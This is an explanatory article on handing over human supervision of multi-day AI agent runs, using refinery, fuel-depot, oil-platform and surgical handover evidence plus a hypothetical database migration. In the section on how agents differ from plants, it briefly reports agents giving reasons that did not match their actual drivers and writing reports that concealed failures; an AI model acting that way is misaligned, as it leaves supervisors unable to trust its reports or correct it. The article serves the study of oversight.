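# Shift handover between human supervisors of long-running AI agents

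## What is handed over when supervision of an agent changes hands

Shift handover is the passing of unfinished work from a person going off duty to the person who takes over. Hospitals, control rooms and air traffic centers depend on it, and poor handovers have contributed to some of their worst accidents. People now also hand over the supervision of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a goal by using software tools and chooses its own steps. Agents can work on one task for days, longer than any person can watch them, so a second person has to take over before the task is finished.

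An *agent run* is one continuous task that takes an agent hours or days and outlasts any one person's shift. The *supervisor* is the person currently watching the run, who answers the agent's requests for approval and can correct or stop it. *Handover* is the transfer of knowledge of the run, and authority over it, from the outgoing supervisor to the incoming one. Some authors call this "handoff", but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses that word in an unrelated sense, for AI companies giving their research work to AI agents.

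In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent spend 72 hours moving its customer database from an old system to a new one. The agent copies the records in batches, compares the copies with the originals, repairs any mismatches, and then connects the company's other software to the new system. It may do most of this without asking, but it may not delete the old records until the data protection officer, the employee who oversees the lawful handling of personal data, approves. The missing approval is a *blocker*, a condition that forbids a particular action until a named person or event resolves it. The officer will not answer before the third day, so the blocker has to stay in force through several changes of supervisor.

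### How an agent run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and most agents work in much the same way. The software combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text called the prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, which can happen after hundreds of tool calls.

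The model keeps nothing between calls. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains that the calling software has to supply the complete history each time. That history must fit into the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and a run of several days can exceed it. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the history with a shorter summary so the run can continue. The summary can omit instructions. Early versions of Codex produced it as ordinary text. The newer version, Bolin writes, also passes along an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, and a supervisor cannot read that item to find out what information the agent still has.

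Compaction shortens what the model works from, but it need not alter the *log*, the full machine record of what the agent did, saw and wrote, which the software can store separately. For agents that operate computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sets out the minimum to record: the version of the policy in force, the evidence the agent retrieved and where it came from, every tool call with its inputs and outputs, the changes the agent proposed and made, and the checks that allowed each change. Such a log is far too long to read at the start of a shift, so the agent or its software writes a *state summary*, a short account of the run, for the next supervisor.

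### Runs that last for days

Early users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, had already run single tasks that took more than a day. Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists jobs of 25, 30 and 36 hours, the longest of which built a chat platform. In January 2026 Cursor described a group of agents that had worked on a web browser for nearly a week, using a model that Fortune (2026) identified as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Later runs lasted longer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result, and Anthropic had its model Claude work for eleven days on a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

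Business tasks can take longer still, mostly because the agent has to wait. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders spare parts and waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods. Software lets such a run continue after a crash by recording the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. When the program restarts, it skips the recorded steps and rebuilds its state from their results.

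All these figures are clock time. The "time horizon" in many reports on AI progress is instead the time a person would need for tasks that an agent completes at a fixed success rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) separates the two. An open run also does not prove that the agent is still working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days. Of the 158 runs of the Astra model that they could classify, 14 contained an explicit sleep after the agent appeared to have finished.

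Well-documented long runs often have one supervisor and no shifts. The fullest account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Sumner had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust through about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. He monitored them alone, reading the output for problems and, when he found one, changing the instructions that had produced it. The agents also worked outside his hours, and saved 602 sets of changes between one and three in the morning on the third day. He could leave them unattended because mistakes would do little harm. The work sat on a separate branch of the code, other copies of Claude reviewed every line, and a test suite with a million assertions checked the result before it reached Bun's users. The ten-day research agent was supervised more lightly, and asked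 the human about two dozen questions, or one every ten hours on average.

The supervisor has more to do when the agent works on a live customer database, which offers less protection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a human overseer may be doing at different moments: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching, intervening, inspecting the result, or investigating an incident. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the mental work this takes. The overseer has to follow the agent's plan over many steps and remember its goals, current state and earlier actions, while judging each request for approval as an expert in the task would. People tire of this and begin to approve without looking. Mitchell and colleagues propose shifts, among other remedies, so that several people share a long task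 and each can rest. Their main text does not explain how one overseer should pass the task to the next.

### The four things a handover must transfer

The *state of the work* comes first, since the incoming supervisor cannot follow anything else without it. In the migration, it covers which tables the agent has copied, which batches failed, what the agent is doing now and what it will do next. Machine records capture this well, but less completely than one might expect. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, had people work on a simulated task under time pressure and interruptions, then write a report for a successor. The researchers estimated from 13 such reports and the matching machine records that the two sources together would save the successor more searching than either would alone.

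Bishop and colleagues also found a good deal of strategy in the human reports, which their measure of state did not count. Strategy belongs to the *reasons behind the work*. Suppose the outgoing supervisor told the agent to copy the billing table last because invoices go out on the second night. The log contains the instruction, but it includes the reason only if the supervisor typed it out. Without the reason, a successor who sees the agent skipping the billing table may well treat this as a mistake and correct it. Sumner's run had a real rule of this sort. Minutes after he started the main translation, copies of Claude that shared one folder began to set aside and discard each other's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. A successor on day five would have found a ban on some ordinary commands and, without knowing the reason, might have lifted it.

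Colleagues pass on reasons through training and conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent has neither professional training nor unwritten knowledge of the organization, so its principal must write the reasons down beforehand, in a form that can be inspected later. The paper's argument is about what the agent needs, but the next supervisor can read the same text.

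*Open worries* are harder to pass on, because forms often have no place for them. Suppose 212 customer addresses differ between the old system and the new. The agent has classed the differences as formatting, but the outgoing supervisor suspects some are real errors and has not had time to look. If the state summary reads "address check complete", that suspicion is lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loss between software components, where the sender has several candidate answers, the interface has room for only one, and the receiver treats that one as settled. A summary with a single status field could lose a supervisor's doubts in the same way.

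State, reasons and worries help the incoming supervisor form a *mental model* of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The outgoing supervisor still has all three after sharing them, but must give up the *authority to approve or stop* when the incoming supervisor takes it over. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes the rules on when an agent may proceed, pause, ask or stop from the question of who authorized an act and can answer for it. The incoming supervisor of the migration needs both, including the limits. They may approve a batch or halt the run, but only the data protection officer can release the old records for deletion. Present practice is often informal. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) observe in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* that a shift handoff may exist only in a chat thread, and their draft standard would make it a structured entry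 in the task's permanent record.

### A criterion, and the missing studies

Bilal and colleagues consider a handover good if another operator or team can recover the current hypothesis, the unresolved uncertainty, the actions taken, the boundary of ownership and the safe next step. The term "hypothesis" comes from fault-finding in networks; in the migration it would be the current explanation of the mismatched addresses. This criterion is useful because it judges a handover by what the recipient can learn from it, so even a complete form fails if its reader cannot say what to do next.

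The *retention rate*, the share of needed items that survive one handover, measures this criterion. Two older practices are meant to raise this rate. In an *overlap*, both supervisors are on duty at the same time. In a *read-back*, the incoming supervisor restates the situation in their own words so that the outgoing one can correct any mistakes.

Almost nobody has studied whether these practices help supervisors of AI agents. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature on agents in network and IT operations up to 28 August 2026 and found no study whose main contribution was a long-term human-factors evaluation of an agent in operation. In the human assessments they did find, people judged whether a diagnosis looked correct or read well, which does not measure handover quality. Their survey covers one field, and a study could exist in another. Bishop and colleagues set out to study handover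 itself, but they scored the reports and did not observe a successor resuming the task.

The evidence therefore has to come from hospitals, air traffic control, process plants and the teams that operate Mars rovers, along with experiments from 2026 in which one AI agent takes over from another. How much of this evidence applies depends on how an agent differs from a patient or a process plant.

### How an agent differs from a patient or a plant

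Unlike a hospital chart, which contains only what staff choose to record, an agent's log can hold everything that passed through its software. An incoming supervisor can therefore in principle recover any action that the outgoing one forgot to mention, but it may be hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that runs in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading one such run would take about 1,000 hours. Very little of a log may matter. The same paper gives the example of a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

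An agent can also answer the incoming supervisor's questions. A reactor can't do this, and a patient can describe the pain but seldom the treatment plan. The agent chose the steps itself and remains available after the outgoing supervisor leaves. But its answers can draw only on what compaction has left in the context window and on whatever it looks up again.

Supervisors can often pause an agent for a briefing, which clinicians cannot do with a patient, and can sometimes return its work to an earlier state. Shahid and colleagues include pause, resume, snapshot and rollback among the standard events of their protocol. A company could even avoid some handovers by pausing the run every night, if it can accept the delay. But during a pause, customers keep changing their addresses in the old database, and the copy goes out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that stop switches and rollbacks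 may be useless against irreversible actions, and deleting the old records could be one.

The pause matters more because agents act quickly. The run of 98 actions took 22 minutes, or about one action every 13 seconds. At that pace, an agent left running during a fifteen-minute briefing would take another 67 actions, and the briefing would be out of date before the incoming supervisor started. Wards and plants also change during a briefing, but their staff seldom have to account for dozens of new decisions by the end of it.

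The difference that calls for most caution is that an agent, unlike a gauge, reports on and explains its own conduct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not match what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Plain errors are also common. When Slack used a stronger model to review 170,000 findings by its security-investigation agents, the model judged that 15.4% either had no evidence behind them or misread the evidence. That figure is only a rough guide because it is itself a model's judgment. A supervisor who starts a shift with only the agent's state summary depends on the system they are supervising for all their information about the run.

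## How information is lost between shifts

People relied on colleagues' accounts of unfinished work long before AI agents existed. In a few cases, a disaster followed an incomplete account, and investigators reconstructed what each shift knew, sometimes hour by hour. One of the most detailed reconstructions concerns an American oil refinery.

### The night before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, operators restarting part of the refinery after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for three hours while none flowed out. The liquid spilled over the top, escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

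The tower separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy product. The restart began during the night, when the night lead operator filled the tower from a small control room near the equipment while the night board operator ran two other units from the central control room. The lead operator did not use the written startup procedure or mark which steps he had completed. The procedure called for a reading of 50 percent on the tower's level gauge, but he filled the tower until the gauge read 99 percent. Operators commonly did this because the level tended to drop later, and losing it altogether could damage the furnace. But the gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and the liquid had risen to 13 feet, four feet above the highest point the gauge could measure. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. A second, independent alarm should also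 have sounded but did not, and the fault was not recorded in the logbook because nobody noticed it.

The lead operator then stopped the startup and left the rest to the day shift. The procedure had no instructions for pausing halfway or for a different crew to resume.

He went home shortly before five o'clock, about an hour before his shift ended, after giving his supervisor and the night board operator a short account of his work. The central logbook contained a single line about it: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, "raff" was raffinate, and to "pack" equipment was refinery slang for filling it. Elsewhere, the Board's report gives the entry as "Packed raff with raff".

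The day board operator arrived shortly after six. The colleague he relieved had not filled the tower and could tell him little beyond what was in the logbook. The man who had filled it had left an hour earlier. The experienced day supervisor might have asked more questions, but he arrived at about 7:15, more than an hour late, and took no handover from anyone on the night shift.

The day operator concluded from the logbook that the night shift had put liquid only in the tower. He later testified that he had not known the heat exchangers, piping and other connected equipment were full too. In his experience, the level in the tower dropped once the pumps started and the connected equipment filled up, so both the initial gauge reading of 97 percent and the slow decline that followed looked normal to him. If he had known the equipment was already full, he would have had less reason to expect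 a decline, though he might still have trusted the gauge.

More misunderstandings followed in the morning. Shift directors left a meeting understanding that the unit would not start, because they believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the operators. The day board operator thought he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage, so he closed the valve through which it left the tower. The day shift's lead operator, who had given the instructions by phone and radio, believed he had been talking about the light product. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed the liquid at 7.9 feet and falling, but the actual level was 158 feet.

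The handover explains only part of this. When the night shift ended, the tower held 13 feet of liquid, and nearly all the rest went in during the day operator's shift. He started with a wrong idea of the unit, and faulty instruments kept him from correcting it. The gauge was out of calibration, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control system showed the flow into and out of the unit on separate screens. One operator, on his twenty-ninth consecutive day of 12-hour shifts, was running three units, and the only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near trailers beside the unit. The Board still counts the failure to pass on the state of the unit from the night shift to the day shift as one of two critical miscommunications that day. It also found that BP had no policy on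 communication between shifts and did not enforce formal handovers.

### Why the logbook entry misled its reader

The day operator received the logbook entry intact, read all of it and understood the slang. Its author remembered the night's work it described, but the day operator had to fill in the rest from his own experience. The entry does mention the "unit", which included more than the tower, but a reader who already pictured liquid only in the tower would not have noticed a conflict.

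Adamson, Lardner and Miller had described this kind of failure ten years earlier in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (1995), in a project at BP's own refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. They argue that a listener constructs a meaning from the words and his or her existing beliefs, and they criticize the habit of treating language as a pipe that carries a thought unchanged from speaker to listener. A listener can therefore receive every word and still misunderstand the speaker, without either person noticing.

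If both people have the same mental model of the plant, a few words are enough, because each can assume what the other means. Adamson and colleagues expect this when the plant is running steadily, when both people are experienced, or when both have been on duty for several shifts in a row. They expect misunderstandings when conditions are abnormal, when one person is returning from a long absence, or when one is much less experienced. The incoming person then has to say what they have understood, so that the outgoing person can notice any mistake. The interrupted startup, which no procedure covered, was abnormal, and the only operator who could have noticed the day operator's mistake had left.

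The theory has some experimental support. Adamson and colleagues cite studies of small groups in which more feedback made communication more accurate but slower. They also watched 15 handovers at Grangemouth, each lasting between 1 and 11 minutes, and saw no evidence of misunderstanding. But an observer can easily miss a misunderstanding that neither speaker has noticed. At Texas City, the operator's inference came to light only through the investigation. It is therefore uncertain how often such errors occur in ordinary handovers.

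Supervisors of agents will often be in the situation where the theory predicts trouble. After 12 hours away, an incoming supervisor may face the results of several thousand actions, and a run seldom settles into a steady state that both people know well. Suppose the state summary for the database migration contains the line "billing table copied". The outgoing supervisor knows that the agent has copied the rows but has not yet compared them with the originals. The incoming supervisor once worked on a migration in which copying and comparing were a single step, so they take the line to mean that the table is ready and approve connecting the invoicing software to it. The line is true, and reading it more carefully would not have helped. The incoming supervisor could see from the log that no comparison took place, but has no reason to look. If the agent wrote the line, the outgoing supervisor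 may not know exactly what "copied" means either.

### Buncefield and the facts that nobody recorded

Information cannot reach the next shift through the records if nobody writes it down. Staff repeatedly failed to record information at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London that exploded on 11 December 2005, injuring more than 40 people. That night, the gauge on a large tank stuck while the tank was filling with gasoline. From 3:05 a.m. the reading stayed constant while the level rose, so the alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow automatically, but it did not work because the people who installed and tested it had not understood that it needed a padlock to hold a lever in position. By 5:37 a.m. the tank was overflowing.

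The gauge had stuck before. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by the British regulators of major industrial hazards, counts 14 occasions since the end of August, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Sometimes a supervisor freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes the depot called in a contractor. The repeated failures did not appear in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. Each shift fixed what looked like a small fault, and a successor who heard only about the latest failure could not tell that the gauge was unreliable.

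The handover form had a similar gap. Three pipelines supplied the depot, but the form was designed only for the one the supervisors controlled. They made notes about the other two ad hoc, if at all. The gasoline that overflowed came through one of those two. The form also recorded only the situation at the end of the shift, so it had no place for an event such as a gauge sticking at midnight and working again by six.

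*Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, by Wilkinson and Lardner, adds details from the investigation, in which Wilkinson took part. Supervisors at the depot handed over face to face, usually for about ten minutes, but had no consistent agreement on what they had to tell each other. On the night of the accident, the people in the control room shared the same mistaken belief about which pipeline was filling which tank, so no disagreement arose that might have exposed the mistake. Some incorrect or inadequate understanding of the pipelines and tanks had already persisted through several earlier handovers. Wilkinson and Lardner point out that 12-hour shifts can help such errors persist. A supervisor who misinforms a colleague in the evening may take over from the same colleague in the morning and hear the error repeated as if someone else had confirmed it.

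As at Texas City, the handover was one weakness among several. The Competent Authority names the stuck gauge and the disabled switch as the immediate causes, and blames both the screens and the handovers for the confusion about the pipelines. The screens showed data for different tanks in windows stacked on top of one another. The supervisors had no independent display of the flow in the two outside pipelines, and they did not know that the flow in one of them had risen from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour shortly before the explosion.

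An agent's log should prevent many losses of this kind, but it does not record what people do elsewhere. Suppose the old customer database occasionally stalls during the migration, and whoever is on duty restarts it from the server's console. The agent's log shows only that a few requests took longer than usual. The fifth supervisor to see a stall thinks it is the first one that has happened, restarts the database, and does not learn that the stalls are becoming more frequent. What was said on a phone call with the data protection officer can be lost in the same way, as can a doubt that the outgoing supervisor never typed.

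### Piper Alpha and the permit in another office

On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, the information lost between shifts had been written down. An explosion on 6 July 1988 set off a series of fires that killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Little physical evidence survived, so the accepted account of the first explosion is the most probable one and relies largely on eyewitnesses. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes that account from the public inquiry's report.

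The platform had a spare pump for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. Two jobs on this pump were open that day, each with its own work permit, the form that authorized a job and showed whether it was finished. One job was a repair of the pump, and the other was a test of a safety valve on its outlet pipe. Workers had removed the valve for the test and fitted a loose metal cover in its place. They could not finish the valve job by the end of the day shift. Their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room, but did not tell the operators what state the job was in.

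At the shift change the outgoing crew discussed the pump repair but did not mention the valve, and nobody had noted it in the control room log or the maintenance log. The two permits had no cross-references, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office. Later in the shift the working pump failed, and production would stop unless the spare could take over. The operators knew about the repair permit, dealt with it, and started the spare. They could not easily have seen the cover from where the pump stood. The cover leaked, and the escaping gas ignited.

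Cullen, who led the inquiry, said in a 2018 speech that the platform had no set procedure for handovers and hardly any monitoring of them. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died in an accident there, partly because the night shift lacked information from the day shift. The company investigated the death but did not examine whether the maintenance teams' handovers were adequate. Cullen also said that a leak at one pump could destroy the whole platform because large gas pipelines ran through it, with no seabed valves to isolate them. Management had rejected such valves as impractical despite written warnings about a prolonged gas fire.

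The repair permit may have made the operators less likely to suspect that another permit was missing. They had found a restriction on the pump and cleared it, as a careful crew would, and had no indication of a second. The same can happen in the migration. Suppose the legal department has asked, in its own ticket system, that nobody alter the records of 40 customers who are suing the company. The state summary correctly lists the data protection officer's missing approval but omits the legal department's request. An incoming supervisor who reads the summary assumes the missing approval is the only restriction on the customer records, and lets the agent correct the mismatched addresses, including some that belong to the 40.

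The ticket could also have been in the agent's own log. If the agent read it on the first day and the summary leaves it out, a supervisor on the third day is about as unlikely to find it among millions of words as the operators were to walk over to the safety office. Because the software records so much, this is probably the most common way that supervisors of agents will lose information. It is also easier to repair than the other losses, because a supervisor who suspects that something is there can search the log or ask the agent to.

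### Unfinished work, and the limits of accident reports

Both the pump and the Texas City tower were between two normal states when the shift changed. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests that this is typical. HSE attributes many accidents to failed communication at handover, and most of them involved planned maintenance. At the Sellafield nuclear site in 1983, for example, failed communication between shifts led to the discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea. People starting a shift cannot infer the condition of equipment under maintenance from how the plant normally works. HSE therefore advises companies to plan maintenance so that one shift can complete it. This is impossible for an agent run that outlasts every shift, such as the migration, which is unfinished from the first batch of records to the last.

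Accident reports can show how information gets lost, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Investigators examine the handovers that preceded an accident, not the far larger number that didn't. They also know the outcome, which can make an omission look more important than it seemed at the time. Measuring the rate of loss requires an experiment in which the researchers know in advance what information there is to pass on.

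### How losses add up over five handovers

In *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (2007), Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues had hospital doctors pass on information about 12 simulated patients through five successive handovers. When the doctors relied on speech alone, 2.5% of the facts remained at the end. When they also took notes, 85.5% remained, and with a printed sheet containing all the information, 99% did.

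These figures cover five handovers together. We can estimate the loss in a single one by assuming that every handover preserves the same share of what is left, the retention rate *r*. The share remaining after five handovers is then *r*⁵. For speech alone, *r*⁵ = 0.025, so *r* is about 0.48. The same calculation gives about 0.97 for notes and 0.998 for the printed sheet. In the table, the shares after one, two and three handovers are calculated from these rates, and only the last column was measured.

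| Method | Retention rate *r* | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 0.48 | 48% | 23% | 11% | 2.5% |
| Speech and notes | 0.97 | 97% | 94% | 91% | 85.5% |
| Printed sheet | 0.998 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99% |

A rate of 0.97 means losing about one fact in 32 at each handover, while 0.998 means losing about one in 500. With 12-hour shifts, the 72-hour migration would have five handovers, the same number as in the experiment, and shorter shifts would add more. If the first supervisor had 40 items to pass on, the last would receive one of them by speech alone, about 34 with notes, and 39 or 40 with a printed sheet.

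The doctors' numbers shouldn't be used to predict how much information supervisors of agents will lose. The facts concerned invented patients, and a supervisor who has watched a run for hours may remember it better than a list. The order of the three methods is more likely to carry over, because a printed sheet can pass from one person to the next unchanged, whereas speech depends on each person's memory. A state summary has this advantage only if its contents also stay the same. If the agent writes a new summary for every shift from whatever compaction has left in its context window, details may drop out or change with each version, as they do when people retell a story.

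The formula also rests on assumptions that can fail, such as a constant rate of loss. The doctors with notes might have lost 3% of the remaining facts at each handover, or 14.5% when they first wrote the notes and nothing afterwards. Both patterns end with 85.5% of the facts retained, and only a count after every handover can distinguish them. In the second case, a company should concentrate on the first handover, and adding more shifts would do little harm.

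A single rate also treats all items as equally likely to survive and equally important. If the rate applied to each item separately, a ban on deleting the old records would have about a one-in-seven chance of being lost over five handovers with notes. The actual chance may be much lower for a ban that everyone talks about and much higher for a minor exception to it. The average also does not show which items are missing, and losing the ban may matter more than keeping the other 39 of 40 items.

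The formula also doesn't cover everything that went wrong in the three accidents. It starts from a list of known items, so it would leave out the unrecorded failures of the Buncefield gauge. It counts an item as retained if the words survive, so it would not register any problem with the Texas City logbook entry. It also does not distinguish true items from false ones. If the first supervisor's printed sheet wrongly lists the billing table as checked by the agent, a retention rate of 0.998 means that the last supervisor will almost certainly believe it too.

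Finally, the formula assumes that a lost item never comes back, but an incoming supervisor can recover items from the agent's log. If the supervisor finds a share *c* of all the items missing at that point after each handover, and the share known before the handover was *x*, the share known afterwards is *rx* + *c*(1 − *rx*). With speech alone (*r* = 0.48) and 30% of the missing items recovered each time, about 64% of the items are available after the first handover and 45% after the fifth, compared with 2.5% after the fifth without the log. Over many handovers, the share levels off at *c* / (1 − *r*(1 − *c*)), also about 45%, instead of falling toward zero.

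The 30% is an illustration, and no single figure would fit all three kinds of loss. A search of the log can turn up the legal department's ticket if the agent has read it. The log also shows that the billing table was never compared, but a supervisor will notice this only if they doubt what "copied" means. The manual restarts of the old database are not in the agent's log, so for them *c* is zero unless the supervisor asks the people who did them or checks the server's records.

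## Deciding how often supervisors should change

A company that runs an agent around the clock has to decide how long each supervisor stays on duty. Longer shifts mean fewer handovers, and so fewer chances to lose information, but they also make supervisors more tired. The evidence for both effects comes from hospitals.

### Operations in which the anesthesiologist changed

During surgery an anesthesiologist keeps the patient unconscious, watches the heart and breathing, and steps in when something goes wrong. Like supervising an agent, the job alternates between long periods of watching and urgent decisions. If the operation outlasts the anesthesiologist's shift, a colleague may take over.

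Researchers used health records to compare 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2015. For 5,941 of them, a second anesthesiologist took over completely during the operation. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, been readmitted to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the patients whose anesthesiologist stayed to the end.

However, the two groups had very different operations. Those with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the others, and about 42% were urgent or emergency cases, compared with 27%. Long, difficult operations are more dangerous and more likely to run past the end of a shift, so the handover group would have done worse even if handovers were harmless, a problem known as confounding.

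To correct for it, the researchers estimated each patient's chance of a handover from the length and type of the operation, the patient's illnesses and other recorded details. They then gave more weight to patients whose care was unusual for their circumstances, such as those who had a very long operation without a handover. After weighting, the two groups' operations had nearly the same average length, and the gap in bad outcomes shrank from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 4.5 to 9.1 points. If handovers caused the whole adjusted gap, one in every 15 would lead to an additional bad outcome.

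Weighting can correct only for what the records contain. Suppose two operations each take five hours. The surgeon planned five hours for the first but only three for the second, and spent the other two stopping a hemorrhage. A correction for length treats the two patients alike, even though the second patient is in more danger and the unplanned hours may also have run into the next shift.

*Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* reports figures from a US hospital that suggest how strong confounding can be. Of the patients who kept the same senior anesthesiologist, 9.4% died in hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 21.5% of those whose senior anesthesiologist changed three or more times. After adjustment, each change raised the odds by only 7%, so three changes would raise a 9.4% risk to about 11%. Most of the rise therefore came from differences between the patients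 and their operations.

Like the Ontario study, other studies of health records found worse outcomes after handovers. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined 102,156 heart operations in the same province and found a death rate over the first 30 days 1.89 times as high after a handover. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and calculated a 44% higher risk from the eight that measured deaths and complications together. That figure is hard to reconcile with the adjusted results the paper lists for the same eight studies, most of which lie between an 11% decrease and a 25% increase. In all but one of the 14 studies, the researchers did not decide which operations had a handover.

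### A trial that assigned handovers at random

The exception is the HandiCAP trial, reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022). Researchers at 12 German centers randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients to have either a complete handover or no handover during major surgery. Random assignment should have made long and difficult operations about equally common in both groups.

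Within 30 days, 30% of the patients with a handover and 33% of those without had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The estimated difference was 2.5 points in favor of handovers, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more. The trial does not show that handovers help, and it cannot rule out that they harm up to about one patient in 50. That upper limit of 1.9 points is still well below 4.5 points, the low end of the Ontario interval. The two teams defined complications somewhat differently, but an effect as large as Ontario's is unlikely under the trial's conditions.

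Those conditions were fairly favorable. The trial left out operations at night and on weekends, when staff may be more tired, according to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by the trial's leader, Melanie Meersch-Dini. In German hospitals, a supervising anesthesiologist also looks after three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the patient may have remained when the doctor in the room changed. In Ontario, one doctor usually cares for one patient directly. None of the German hospitals had a standardized handover protocol, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on.

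The trial also compared one handover with none, whereas a 72-hour agent run needs a series of them. An incoming supervisor has no display that shows a missing approval, whereas a new anesthesiologist can immediately see the patient's pulse and blood pressure on a screen. HandiCAP is good evidence that a change of person need not be dangerous in itself, but it does not justify changing supervisors as often as a company likes.

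### Trials of doctors' working hours

Three American trials tested shift length directly among residents, doctors in specialist training who often work 24 hours or more at a stretch. Limiting their shifts reduces fatigue but forces them to hand over more patients.

The FIRST trial let some surgical training programs keep first-year residents on duty beyond the usual 16 hours so that they could stay with a patient. According to the trial group's summary, *First Trial*, 9.1% of patients in these flexible programs died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% in the standard programs. The comparison covered 138,691 patients.

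The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in 63 internal-medicine programs. *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible rules as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 1 percentage point. They narrowly did so, with an upper limit of 0.93 points.

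Neither result means that fatigue is harmless. The iCOMPARE group measured the sleep of 398 first-year residents and found that those in flexible programs averaged 6.85 hours a day, compared with 7.03 in standard programs. That difference of about 11 minutes is too small to treat one group as tired and the other as rested. Even so, the group could not establish that residents on flexible hours were as alert as those on standard hours.

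*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the ROSTERS trial, which compared two schedules for residents in six children's intensive care units. Residents worked shifts of 24 hours or more for eight months and shifts of at most 16 hours for another eight. With the shorter shifts, they slept nearly four hours more a week. Surprisingly, they also made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0.

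Additional handovers don't seem to explain this, because all six units had more of them, but errors rose in only three, stayed about the same in two and fell in one. Landrigan and colleagues suspect the workload. The hospitals had shortened the shifts without adding enough staff, so each resident cared for 8.8 patients on average instead of 6.7. Adjusting for this gave anything from 46% fewer errors with the shorter shifts to 32% more, depending on the statistical model, so the explanation remains unproven. It does fit an earlier trial by the same group, in which the hospital added a fourth resident to keep the workload constant and residents made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts than on the short ones.

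Companies can make the mistake of shortening shifts without planning for the lost hours. If five supervisors each work five shifts a week, cutting shifts from 12 hours to 8 removes a third of the supervised hours. The company then has to hire more people or give each supervisor more runs to watch, and watching more runs could reduce supervisors' attention by more than the shorter shifts improve it.

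The wider literature does not settle whether shorter shifts make patients safer. A review by Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, found no significant effect on deaths in randomized trials. Across all studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, the odds of death were 16% lower, but most of these studies were not randomized, and the reviewers could not adjust for differences between patients. In surveys described by Harvard Medical School, residents reported over a third fewer medical errors and injuries from care after the 16-hour limit took effect, but hospitals changed in many other ways over the same years.

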